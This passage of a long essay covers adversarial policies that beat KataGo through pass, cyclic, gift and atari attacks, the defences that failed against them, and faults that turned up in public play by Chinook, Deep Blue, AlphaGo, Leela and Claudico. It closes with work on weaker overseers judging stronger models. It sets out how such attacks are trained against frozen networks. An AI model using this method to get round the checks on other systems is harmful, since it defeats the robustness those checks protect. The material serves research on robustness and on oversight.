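Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed while training the attacker, as it is when someone downloads and runs the program. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage was being able to feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output. It did not use the network's weights, so the same method would work on any program that an attacker can run a copy of.

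The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the attacker played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since imitating KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo rather than beat it.

The search used by Wang and colleagues' attacker also differed from AlphaZero's, which uses one network to choose moves for both sides. That makes sense in self-play, where both sides do use the same network. The attacker's search uses the attacker's network on the attacker's turns, but on KataGo's turns it picks a move at random according to the probabilities in KataGo's policy. Suppose an attacking move fails against only one reply, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 2 percent. A search that always used the best reply would reject the move. The attacker's search picks that reply in only about one simulation in fifty, so it rates the move highly.

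This prediction ignores KataGo's search, which may find a better reply than its policy alone. The researchers also tried a version that runs the full search on each of KataGo's turns. This predicts replies more accurately but multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they trained with the policy-only version.

An attacker that starts with random settings will lose almost every game against a finished Go program. This is probably why Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker failed. Wang and colleagues therefore started with weaker opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the attacker first played an early network and moved on to a later one whenever it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, the researchers gradually gave KataGo more search. The attacker could also learn something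 from its losses, because it was also trained to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game.

### The pass attack and the argument about scoring

The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo's latest network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

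The attacker took one corner of the board and scattered stones over the rest, where they could not survive. KataGo then passed, although it could still have captured them, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. KataGo was playing under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are designed for computers and treat every stone left on the board as alive. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's territory did not count, while the attacker's corner counted in full.

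Critics objected that the attack won only on a technicality, which is also true of Timbers and colleagues' Go attacker. But KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules and was configured to play by them, and its creator, David Wu, independently confirmed the weakness. The weakness was limited, though, because the attack worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all.

Wang and colleagues avoided the dispute by preventing KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against this corrected program, which exposed a much more serious weakness.

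### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

In Go, stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point beside it. The second attacker wins by capturing one enormous group that KataGo rates as safe.

The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, follows one of these wins move by move. The attacker mostly played near the edges, leaving KataGo in control of the centre. From move 74, it began using stones that looked dead to encircle KataGo's stones in the top left. Over the next hundred or so moves, it led KataGo into building a group that connected to itself in a ring. In this kind of attack, which the researchers call the cyclic attack, the ring surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones while more of the attacker's stones close in from outside.

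An amateur can save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. That group has few empty points beside it and cannot escape, so the only difficulty is capturing it in time. If the group has three empty points beside it, all of which also adjoin the ring, KataGo needs three moves to fill them and capture it. If the ring has two more empty points on its outer side when KataGo starts, KataGo finishes first. If it has only one, the attacker fills that point and then captures the ring by playing on the last empty point inside. KataGo can safely play elsewhere for a long time, but it continues to do so after it should have responded to the attack.

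For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate often changes to a likely loss only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues also compared the activity inside KataGo's network for two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring closed in one and open in the other. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer but differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. When KataGo's developer later trained it to resist the attack, the activity changed in much the same places. This is good evidence that the fault has to do with closed rings rather than some other feature of the positions, but it doesn't explain what the network calculates wrongly.

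### Ten million visits, other programs and a human attacker

The cyclic attacker used 600 visits per move in all the games below. The corrected KataGo is the version that could not pass early.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Corrected | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
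| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two percentages are imprecise, because the standard error for 50 games is about 6 points. But KataGo lost most of its games even at ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. More search helps KataGo but is not a practical defence. The attacker gained nothing from more than 600 visits, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

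Training the cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at just under 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the attacker's share to 10 percent.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

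A person adapted to other programs much better than the attacker did. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone else ran on KGS, an online Go server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

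Pelrine's wins are the best evidence that the weakness is general, because he had to respond to whatever the program played and so must have understood a strategy that works in many positions. A program trained to attack might have found only one exact sequence of moves that happens to beat one network.

### Why self-play had not exposed the fault

In theory, idealised self-play eventually produces a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but actual training covers only a tiny share of possible positions. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wu suggested that looped groups are hard for programs like KataGo to evaluate and very rarely come up.

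Self-play also gives neither side a reason to create such groups. Capturing a ring takes a hundred moves, and the plan looks hopeless to any player that judges the ring safe. In self-play both sides use the same network, so both evaluate the ring as safe. The side that could attack therefore rarely tries, and the training games contain few losses that would correct the evaluation. Tseng and colleagues likewise suspect that playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons in the same way discourages exploration.

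Matches between versions have the same limitation. KataGo's training site bases its ratings on about two million games among the project's own networks. It varies the networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warns that the ratings may still be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another. This variety does not help if every network misjudges rings.

KataGo beats professionals but loses to an attacker that loses to amateurs. Some researchers had expected such cycles, in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first, to become less common as players of a game like Go improve. Wang and colleagues put the attacker on the Go server KGS for a month so that people could confirm that amateurs beat it, and novices did.

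Professionals and amateurs had practised with KataGo and used it to analyze games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

### New attacks on defended programs

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. KataGo's developers devised the first, which trains the program on hand-made positions that contain rings. The second alternates between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaces KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that was developed for images and processes the board differently.

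None of the defences stopped the attackers. The table shows how the attackers trained against each defended program performed. The last column gives the computing used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it was developed from, as a percentage of that used to train its target. Wang and colleagues had already tested the network from May 2023.

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
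|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
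| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### KataGo's training on ring positions

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08 percent of its self-play games began from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He kept the share small to correct the fault without weakening KataGo's ordinary play. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. The retrained attacker still used rings, but built them slightly differently.

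Wu added more positions as online players discovered other ring shapes, and games started from these positions grew to a few tenths of a percent of the total. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received a year of this training. One attacker found another variant of the cyclic attack. The other, trained from an early version of an attacker that did not yet use rings, found a new weakness.

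In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the attacker captures both with a single stone. KataGo cannot capture that stone in return, because doing so would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which Go's superko rule forbids. The attacker has arranged its stones so that capturing the two stones brings one of its dead groups back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

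A person would not offer the two stones, and Tseng and colleagues note that offering them would not help KataGo even without the superko rule, so this attack is harder to dismiss as a quirk of the rules than the pass attack. KataGo had also trained with the rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The attacker won 91 percent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, well above the 64 that the researchers consider enough for superhuman play. With more search, KataGo avoided the mistake more often.

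In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the network from May 2024, and their new attacker beat it with a larger, oblong ring. Training this attacker took little compute because the researchers started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. It needed only 293 more GPU-days, compared with 41,511 for the program it beat.

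### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with KataGo's 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. They used a far larger share of attacker games than Wu did because they were willing to lose some of KataGo's strength in ordinary games.

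KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against each attacker when it used 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. It seldom reached 100 percent, although the attackers played terribly by ordinary standards. After nine rounds, the ninth attacker still won 42 percent of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits. People see little difference between the rings these attackers build and find them all about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn almost every variation separately.

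The researchers also trained an attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on their website, shows how it gets KataGo to form bamboo joints, pairs of stones with two empty points between them. These connections are normally strong, but KataGo builds a large ring out of them and eventually fills the last empty point beside its own group, which lets the attacker capture the ring. The researchers named this the atari attack, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move.

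The repeated training helped the network resist new attacks when it searched more deeply. The atari attacker's success rate fell from 81 percent at 512 visits to 4 percent at 4,096, and another new attacker, called stall, also failed against deeper search. The original attack had lost little of its success against the undefended network at 4,096 visits.

But training against attacks also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network beat the defended one 66 percent of the time, a difference of about 115 Elo. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think it would help most to find varied attacks with less computing, since KataGo learns to resist a fixed attack fairly quickly.

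### Replacing the convolutional network

A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points at each layer, so information from distant parts of a large ring takes several layers to combine. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. A transformer can relate any two points on the board within a single layer, so if Wu's explanation were right, a transformer might not have the weakness.

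Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. After further training against the transformer, the cyclic attacker won 78 percent of their games at 65,536 visits. Without that training, the attacker had never played against a transformer but still won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

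The fault therefore does not require a convolutional network. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, had blamed convolutions but conceded that he seemed to have been wrong, though he thought the new attack looked distinctly different. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack. They also mention a separate study in which a network combining both designs was more robust against cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

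The attacker's training compute in the table, 467 percent of the transformer's, is high mostly because the transformer had received so little training, so it is weak evidence that the defence worked. The original attacker accounts for 2,223 of the 2,632 GPU-days. The additional training took 409, about three quarters of what the transformer had needed.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since these programs all learned that way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while people try to exploit it. A contributor to the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go* suggested also training KataGo on toroidal Go, where opposite edges of the board join, because ring-shaped groups are said to be more common there.

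One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove. The worrying alternative was that someone could always train a new attacker, however many problems the developers fixed. The results so far are closer to this alternative, since new attackers beat every defended program. But most of the reliable attacks still rely on rings, so they do not show that KataGo has an endless supply of unrelated weaknesses.

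### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has improved considerably since the May 2024 network, but its developers have not reported whether it resists cyclic attacks any better. Outside contributors trained a strong network, announced on KataGo's training site in March 2026, and a larger, very strong one, announced in April. According to its release notes, KataGo 1.16.5 added experimental support for training transformers. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the project released transformer networks that summer, and they misread complicated fights less often.

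The newer networks may well be harder to beat, because each generation so far has resisted the attacks its developers already knew about. But Tseng and colleagues' experiment showed that using a transformer does not by itself protect a program from attack. Ratings and ordinary matches cannot show whether the newer networks are harder to exploit, so someone would have to train new attackers against them.

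In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said during a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. He described messy play that slowly wears the program down and works even after giving it nine handicap stones, according to the Chinese outlet 三言财经 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This sounds like the cyclic attack and Pelrine's handicap games, but Ke gave no results against a current network. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick. That is plausible because other programs of similar design have the weakness, but outsiders cannot check because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

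### Average strength and worst-case strength

The title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* states one possible conclusion, that a program strong players can beat is not superhuman. This objection is reasonable because the rules of Go allow cyclic attacks, and Pelrine won under the usual conditions of an online server. If "superhuman" means that no person can beat the program in a fair game, KataGo's 2022 network was not superhuman.

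The other reading is that average strength and worst-case strength are different quantities, as match results and exploitability are in poker. A match in July 2026 supports this reading. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but only after receiving a two-stone handicap. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He planned to avoid fights and take safe territory, and he began that game about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5. People in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success.

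Shin therefore needed two extra stones to win by ordinary play, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, won after giving KataGo nine. The comparison isn't exact, because they faced different networks under different conditions, but that can't explain a difference of eleven stones, and no single rating of KataGo could account for both results. The second reading fits the evidence better. It also means that anyone who calls a program superhuman should specify against which opponents.

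Ordinary improvement does not remove every weakness from a Go program. Wu's KataGo project released a version trained for 9 by 9 boards. According to the release notes, it was much stronger on average at that size than the main network, but probably played a small proportion of lines worse because it had different blind spots.

Worst-case strength needs a careful definition, since nobody expects a program to play Go perfectly and KataGo also loses half-point endgames to an exact solver. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring it by the compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games without using more compute per move than the program. If that share is half, the figure cannot exceed the compute used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win about half the games. Tests can only show that the true figure is no higher than the lowest training compute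 of any successful attacker found so far. For the May 2024 network, that was 9 percent of the network's own training compute, used to train an attacker that won three quarters of its games at 4,096 visits.

They also define a program as human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not improve its results by taking over for a few moves, even if an all-knowing observer chose which ones. The person must make the better moves consistently and on purpose, without hindsight. The definition therefore allows mistakes that people would also make, such as missing a deep combination. KataGo does not meet even this standard against trained attackers. An amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the small group inside the ring, or avoid giving away two stones, and KataGo would then win.

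## Faults found in matches and public use

Opponents, users and spectators have exposed faults that a program's internal tests missed. The players who learned the cyclic attack deliberately looked for KataGo's weakness, but developers have often learned of a fault by accident, when their program lost a game or did something strange in public. They then had to find out whether the program had really gone wrong, which a spectator's opinion could seldom settle.

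### Chinook against Marion Tinsley

In August 1992 Chinook played the checkers champion Marion Tinsley in London. Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and the other 33 were draws. Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* describes the match and the weeks before it.

Chinook's worst fault was found a week before its match against Tinsley. The team had revised the program's knowledge of checkers and tested the new version against the old one, and its score of 53.5 percent was not a statistically significant improvement. The new version then lost its first two matches at the US Open. The loss to Cravens revealed a major error in how Chinook judged positions where one side is a checker down. The error had been in the program for a long time, so the old version probably shared it and could not exploit it. It had also affected a recent loss to Don Lafferty, but the team had not recognised it then.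 After the error was fixed, Chinook won its next five matches and drew the last. Schaeffer was convinced that Tinsley would have won easily if the error had remained.

Tinsley had also noticed the weakness and told Schaeffer about it. In game 14, Tinsley reached an ending a checker down and lost. Chinook had searched 23 plies ahead, reached positions in its endgame database and found a win that most of the audience had missed. Several experienced masters had congratulated Tinsley on a beautiful draw.

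More faults appeared during the match.

| Game | What went wrong | Result | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chinook underrated the danger to checkers that a king could attack from behind | Loss | Added a rule before game 13 |
| 7 | The same | Draw, after Tinsley missed a win | The same |
| 11 | The audience's display program crashed and took Chinook with it | Agreed draw | Entered moves into the display by hand |
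| 18, 20 and 22 | Chinook did not move | Forfeit, then two draws | Added code against a suspected cause |
| 25 | Chinook did not recognise a prepared opening because the moves came in a different order | Loss | Schaeffer mentions no repair |

Deeper search exposed another mistake in game 5. Chinook reported that the game was a draw and made its move. When it later spent a few more minutes on the same position, it rejected that move and found one that did draw. Schaeffer had learned to be wary of such reports. He estimated that the first was correct about 65 percent of the time, the second, which followed a deeper search, 95 percent, and the third 99 percent.

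The team tested the new rule about vulnerable checkers overnight. The tests showed that it did no harm, but not whether it helped. They used it anyway because they feared losing the same way again. The rule may have mattered in game 14, which Chinook won, but Schaeffer could not tell. The team could not play thousands of test games in the middle of a match.

Game 25 also exposed a weakness in the design. Chinook's search had found a long win for Tinsley, so the program gave up a checker to avoid it. The sacrifice lost just as surely, and Schaeffer thought Chinook should have made Tinsley prove that he had seen the long win. Like most game programs, Chinook chose moves as if its opponent could see everything its search had found. A test against perfect play would not count the sacrifice as an error, because the position was already lost.

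### A program that stopped moving

Chinook was leading the match by a point when it failed to move in game 18, a fault people could see without understanding checkers. It had 33 minutes left for four moves and made none, although an internal alarm should have forced it to move when time ran short. The team intervened two minutes before the deadline and, after meeting with Tinsley and the organisers, resigned a drawn position.

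The cause was much harder to find. The hotel had turned off the air conditioning overnight, so the team first suspected the heat. They spent the weekend running a program that simulated the conditions of the failure, but Chinook never stopped. They did find an unrelated mistake that could make the search up to three times slower. It had gone unnoticed because it didn't affect the correctness of Chinook's moves.

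When Chinook stopped again in game 22, the team switched to another computer and kept the stalled program for inspection. Its state suggested a deadlock, in which a program waits for something that can never happen. Chinook ran on eight processors, and perhaps only one could print at a time. If the alarm interrupted a processor while it was printing, Chinook would have to wait to print its move until the interrupted job finished, which it never could. The team added code to prevent this, and the fault did not return.

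That explanation remained unproved. The same software had played 101 games on the same machine without stopping, and then stopped in three of the next five. If the fault had been equally likely in every game, the chance of all three failures falling in the last five would be about 1 in 19,000. The conditions had therefore probably changed, but Schaeffer could not say how. Heat is a poor explanation, since the fault came back two days later.

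### Correct databases and wrong moves

Kingsrow lost a game from a drawn position at the 2002 world computer checkers championship and fell out of contention for the title. The endgame database gave the correct result for the position, so the developers could be sure the program was at fault. The bug was in the code that read the database. Such a bug can make an undamaged file virtually corrupt, as Hurd and Haworth put it. Checksums and the consistency check on the stored results would have missed it, because they test only the file. To find the bug before the championship, a tester would have had to look up positions through Kingsrow's own reading code and compare the answers with known results.

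In 2018, people watching Leela Chess Zero saw it give away material for nothing when there were seven pieces on the board and it had an almost certain win. Sometimes it went on to draw or even lose. The developers explained this in LCZero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame*.

Version 0.17.0 of Leela could use only one of the two kinds of endgame table it needed. That kind records whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss. The other records how far the winning side is from the next capture or pawn move, which lets an engine choose a move that makes progress. Without it, Leela could look up a position only immediately after a capture or pawn move, and had to play all other positions without the tables.

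Suppose Leela estimated its chance of winning at 99 percent with seven pieces on the board. If it let the opponent capture one, the database would list the six-piece position as a win, which Leela would count as 100 percent. It would therefore give the piece away to gain one percentage point. But the database could not guide its next moves, and the six-piece win might be very difficult. If Leela could win such an ending only 80 percent of the time, the sacrifice would actually lower its chance of winning by 19 percentage points.

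Giving away the piece was not an error when graded against perfect play, because the position was still a win. By that standard, a tester would have found mistakes only later, when Leela failed to finish the game. A match between versions might also have failed to reveal the problem, since the developers reported that the partial support made Leela stronger on average.

The fix was to read the other tables as well. The developers had already written the code for this but had not tested it, so they left it out of the version about to play in a public computer championship. They considered asking the organisers to switch off Leela's database for the season instead, but thought they probably wouldn't.

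### Deep Blue's stray rook move

Deep Blue lost the first game of its 1997 rematch with Garry Kasparov. According to the game record in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, it moved a rook to d1 on move 44, Kasparov advanced a pawn, and the game ended. In the popular story, a bug made Deep Blue choose the rook move at random, Kasparov took it for deep strategy, and he lost the match because of the confusion. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports speculation that Deep Blue won the match only because of this bug.

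Deep Blue's developers confirm that the rook move was random. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program was already losing and had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to another move. The team did not have to judge whether the rook move was good to know there was a fault, because the program had not played the move its search had chosen.

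Popular accounts of the Deep Blue bug usually omit that the team already knew about it. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a contributor quotes the book about the project by Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's designer. A smaller version of the machine had thrown away a pawn for no reason in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. The team traced this to a bug in how the program managed its time, but had not been able to fix it. After the first game against Kasparov, a programmer worked late and fixed the bug that "had haunted us for over a month". Earlier in the discussion, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt had called the story nonsense, arguing that nobody would program an engine to choose random moves. He accepted that the bug was real when he saw the quotation.

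Chinook and Deep Blue both failed because of faults in their clock-handling code. Benchmarks with a fixed search depth do not test such code, and a fault that depends on exact timing may not appear when developers repeat the position.

The bug is well documented, but its effect on the match is speculation. Campbell thought the random move might have led Kasparov to overestimate Deep Blue, which would explain why Kasparov resigned a position in the second game that he could perhaps have drawn. Campbell called this only a theory. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard reported that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had not affected him. Greengard said that Deep Blue had unsettled Kasparov with its strong play in the second game, where it avoided a trap he had set that computers usually fell into.

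### AlphaGo's fourth game

In the fourth game of the 2016 match in Seoul, Lee Sedol's move 78 wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. According to WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's value network still gave it about a 70 percent chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate "dived on move 87".

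The falling estimate was good evidence of a fault, even for someone who could not read the position. Either the initial estimate of 70 percent was too high, or some of the moves AlphaGo chose between 79 and 87 were bad. The consistency check on an engine's recommended moves uses the same reasoning, except that here Lee supplied the replies. AlphaGo never recovered, and resigned.

AlphaGo's policy network had thought Lee's move very unlikely to be played. In the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude recalls an interview in which Hassabis put the probability below 1 in 10,000. The search bonus U rises with the policy's probability and falls with each visit, so an unvisited move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets the same bonus as a 1 in 10 move that has been visited 999 times. The search would therefore spend very little time on Lee's move unless the alternatives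 looked much worse.

The low probability cannot be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game, which AlphaGo's search did find. A search can overcome a low probability if the value network scores the resulting positions highly. In the fourth game the value network was also wrong. It still rated AlphaGo as ahead after Lee had played his move, when the search no longer had to find it.

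Hassabis told reporters that the defeat would help his team find weaknesses it needed to fix, according to Fortune (2016). In a later talk about AlphaGo, the speaker suggested several possible causes, including that the answer to Lee's move was too deep for the search to find, or that the value network had seen too few similar positions in training. The speaker said that the latest version no longer had the problem. However, handling one position correctly is weak evidence of a fix, because a network can learn the right answer there and still misjudge similar positions, as KataGo did with rings.

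### Bet sizes that poker programs had not prepared for

A poker professional who suspects a weakness in a program can test it by making the same unusual bet over many hands, as the four professionals who beat Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico did in 2015. Claudico had the same weakness to unfamiliar bet sizes as the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested.

Sam Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, later described a hand in which this went badly wrong. Both players started with 20,000 chips. Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit, put in nearly half its chips before any public cards appeared, and then folded when its opponent bet everything. Calling would have cost about 10,000 chips for a chance at a pot of 40,000, so Claudico needed to win only a quarter of the time to break even. Its opponent had a pair of nines, which Claudico's cards beat about a third of the time.

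Claudico folded because it had rounded an earlier raise down to a size it had prepared for. It then followed a strategy for a smaller pot, to which it would have contributed only about 7,000 chips. In that pot, calling would take another 13,000 chips and Claudico would need to win 32.5 percent of the time, so folding looked reasonable. The mistake was easy to confirm because the pot size and the amount needed to call were both on record. A poor bluff would have been harder to confirm, since no one can tell from one hand whether a program bluffs too often.

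The same university's next program, Libratus, repaired such gaps during its match against four professionals in January 2017. Each day the professionals looked for bet sizes that it handled badly. Overnight, a supercomputer picked out sizes that they had often used in the early betting and that were far from any in the program's prepared strategy, calculated replies, and added them to the strategy for the following days. Libratus had less need for these repairs in the later betting rounds because it could work out a new strategy during the hand for the exact bet size.

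With this method, no one had to identify a hand that Libratus had played wrongly. A bet size that opponents use often and that is far from any the program has prepared for is a likely source of rounding errors. The new replies were also meant to be sound in general, not to exploit those four players' habits. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands, but the result does not show how much of that margin came from the overnight repairs.

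### Good moves that looked like bugs

Many suspected faults turn out to be good moves. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell recalls that Deep Blue's developers were often upset by a move and assumed it was a bug, then discovered after a long investigation that every other move lost or made the position much worse. This happened more often as the program improved, until a strange move was almost always a good one.

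The team still investigated strange moves, because some revealed faults. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against Deep Blue every day and sent the developers notes on anything suspicious. The program continually printed the line of play it expected, and Benjamin also reported bad moves that appeared there for an instant and vanished as the search went deeper. Campbell's team traced each suspicious move to the search, the evaluation or a mistake by Benjamin. This work took most of Campbell's time.

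On move 37 of the second game against Kasparov, Deep Blue moved a bishop to e4, a famous example of a good move that looked suspicious. According to Hyatt, Kasparov believed that queen to b6 would have won a pawn, that any computer would have taken it, and that Deep Blue must therefore have had human help.

Hyatt compared Deep Blue's log with an analysis by his own program, Crafty. Deep Blue at first preferred the queen move, with a score of 55. A deeper search lowered that to 32, and Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which scored 37. Crafty also switched to the bishop move, at 0.70 pawns, after its score for the queen move fell from 1.13 to 0.51. The queen move therefore did not win a pawn safely, and a program could reject it without human help. This counters the accusation, which rested on the claim that no computer would choose the bishop move, but it does not prove that the bishop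 move was the best available.

Chinook's audience made a similar mistake in the fourth game against Tinsley. Spectators criticised one of its moves and suggested another. Chinook had already found that both led to a draw, and its programmers had designed it to choose the drawing move that gave the opponent the most chances to go wrong. Schaeffer writes that strong players in the audience often misunderstood what was happening on the board.

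### Faults that nobody reports

Known cases are a biased sample of a program's faults. People investigate a move when the program loses, stops or changes its evaluation sharply, but they seldom look for mistakes in a game it won comfortably. The opponent also has to be good enough to punish the mistake. In his seventh game against Chinook, Tinsley overlooked a winning move and insisted afterwards that the position had been a draw. He conceded the next morning that he was wrong, a correction that a weaker or less honest player might never have made.

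Search also hides faults. Campbell said that a chess program can play reasonably even when its code contains "the most horrendous errors you can imagine". If one part of the evaluation is wrong, the search usually still avoids losing material, and spectators see nothing odd. By 1997 commercial chess programs were too weak for Deep Blue's developers to learn anything from playing against them, so the developers brought in grandmasters.

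Matches against champions are also too short to reveal rare faults. If a fault appears once in 1,000 games, the chance of seeing it is 0.6 percent in a six-game match like Kasparov's and about 4 percent in the 39 games between Chinook and Tinsley. Public use produces many more games, but most users have no reason to question a move by a program that plays much better than they do.

The record also favors faults that can be confirmed. A crash is obvious, and a database can settle an ending with few pieces. A slightly inferior move in a complicated middlegame leaves no such evidence, so a report about it usually ends in disagreement and is not recorded as a fault. The share of confirmed reports that involve endings, crashes or sudden collapses is therefore weak evidence of how often programs go wrong elsewhere.

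## Experiments with weaker judges of stronger players and models

Engine developers seldom had to judge a stronger program's moves themselves, because they could use the rules, match results and endgame databases. Other researchers have tested directly how well a weaker player or model can supervise a stronger one. They have taught people a program's ideas, given a weak player advisers who might lie, trained strong language models on weak models' answers, and estimated how an overseer's chances of success fall as the gap in ability grows.

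### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

People might judge a program better if they understood more of the ideas it uses. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses but people do not, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

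AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, called activations. When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one line of play to the others. The researchers looked for a pattern v in the activations that is at least as strong in the preferred line (z⁺) as in a worse one (z⁻):

minimise ‖v‖₁ so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small sets most entries to zero, so the pattern involves only a few of the numbers. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Each solution v was a candidate concept.

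The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move, since these positions probably involve ideas learned late in training. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the final version's move in that concept's positions, could learn to do so from examples. This requirement eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They also dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

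Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, the natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then moved it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight.

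| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
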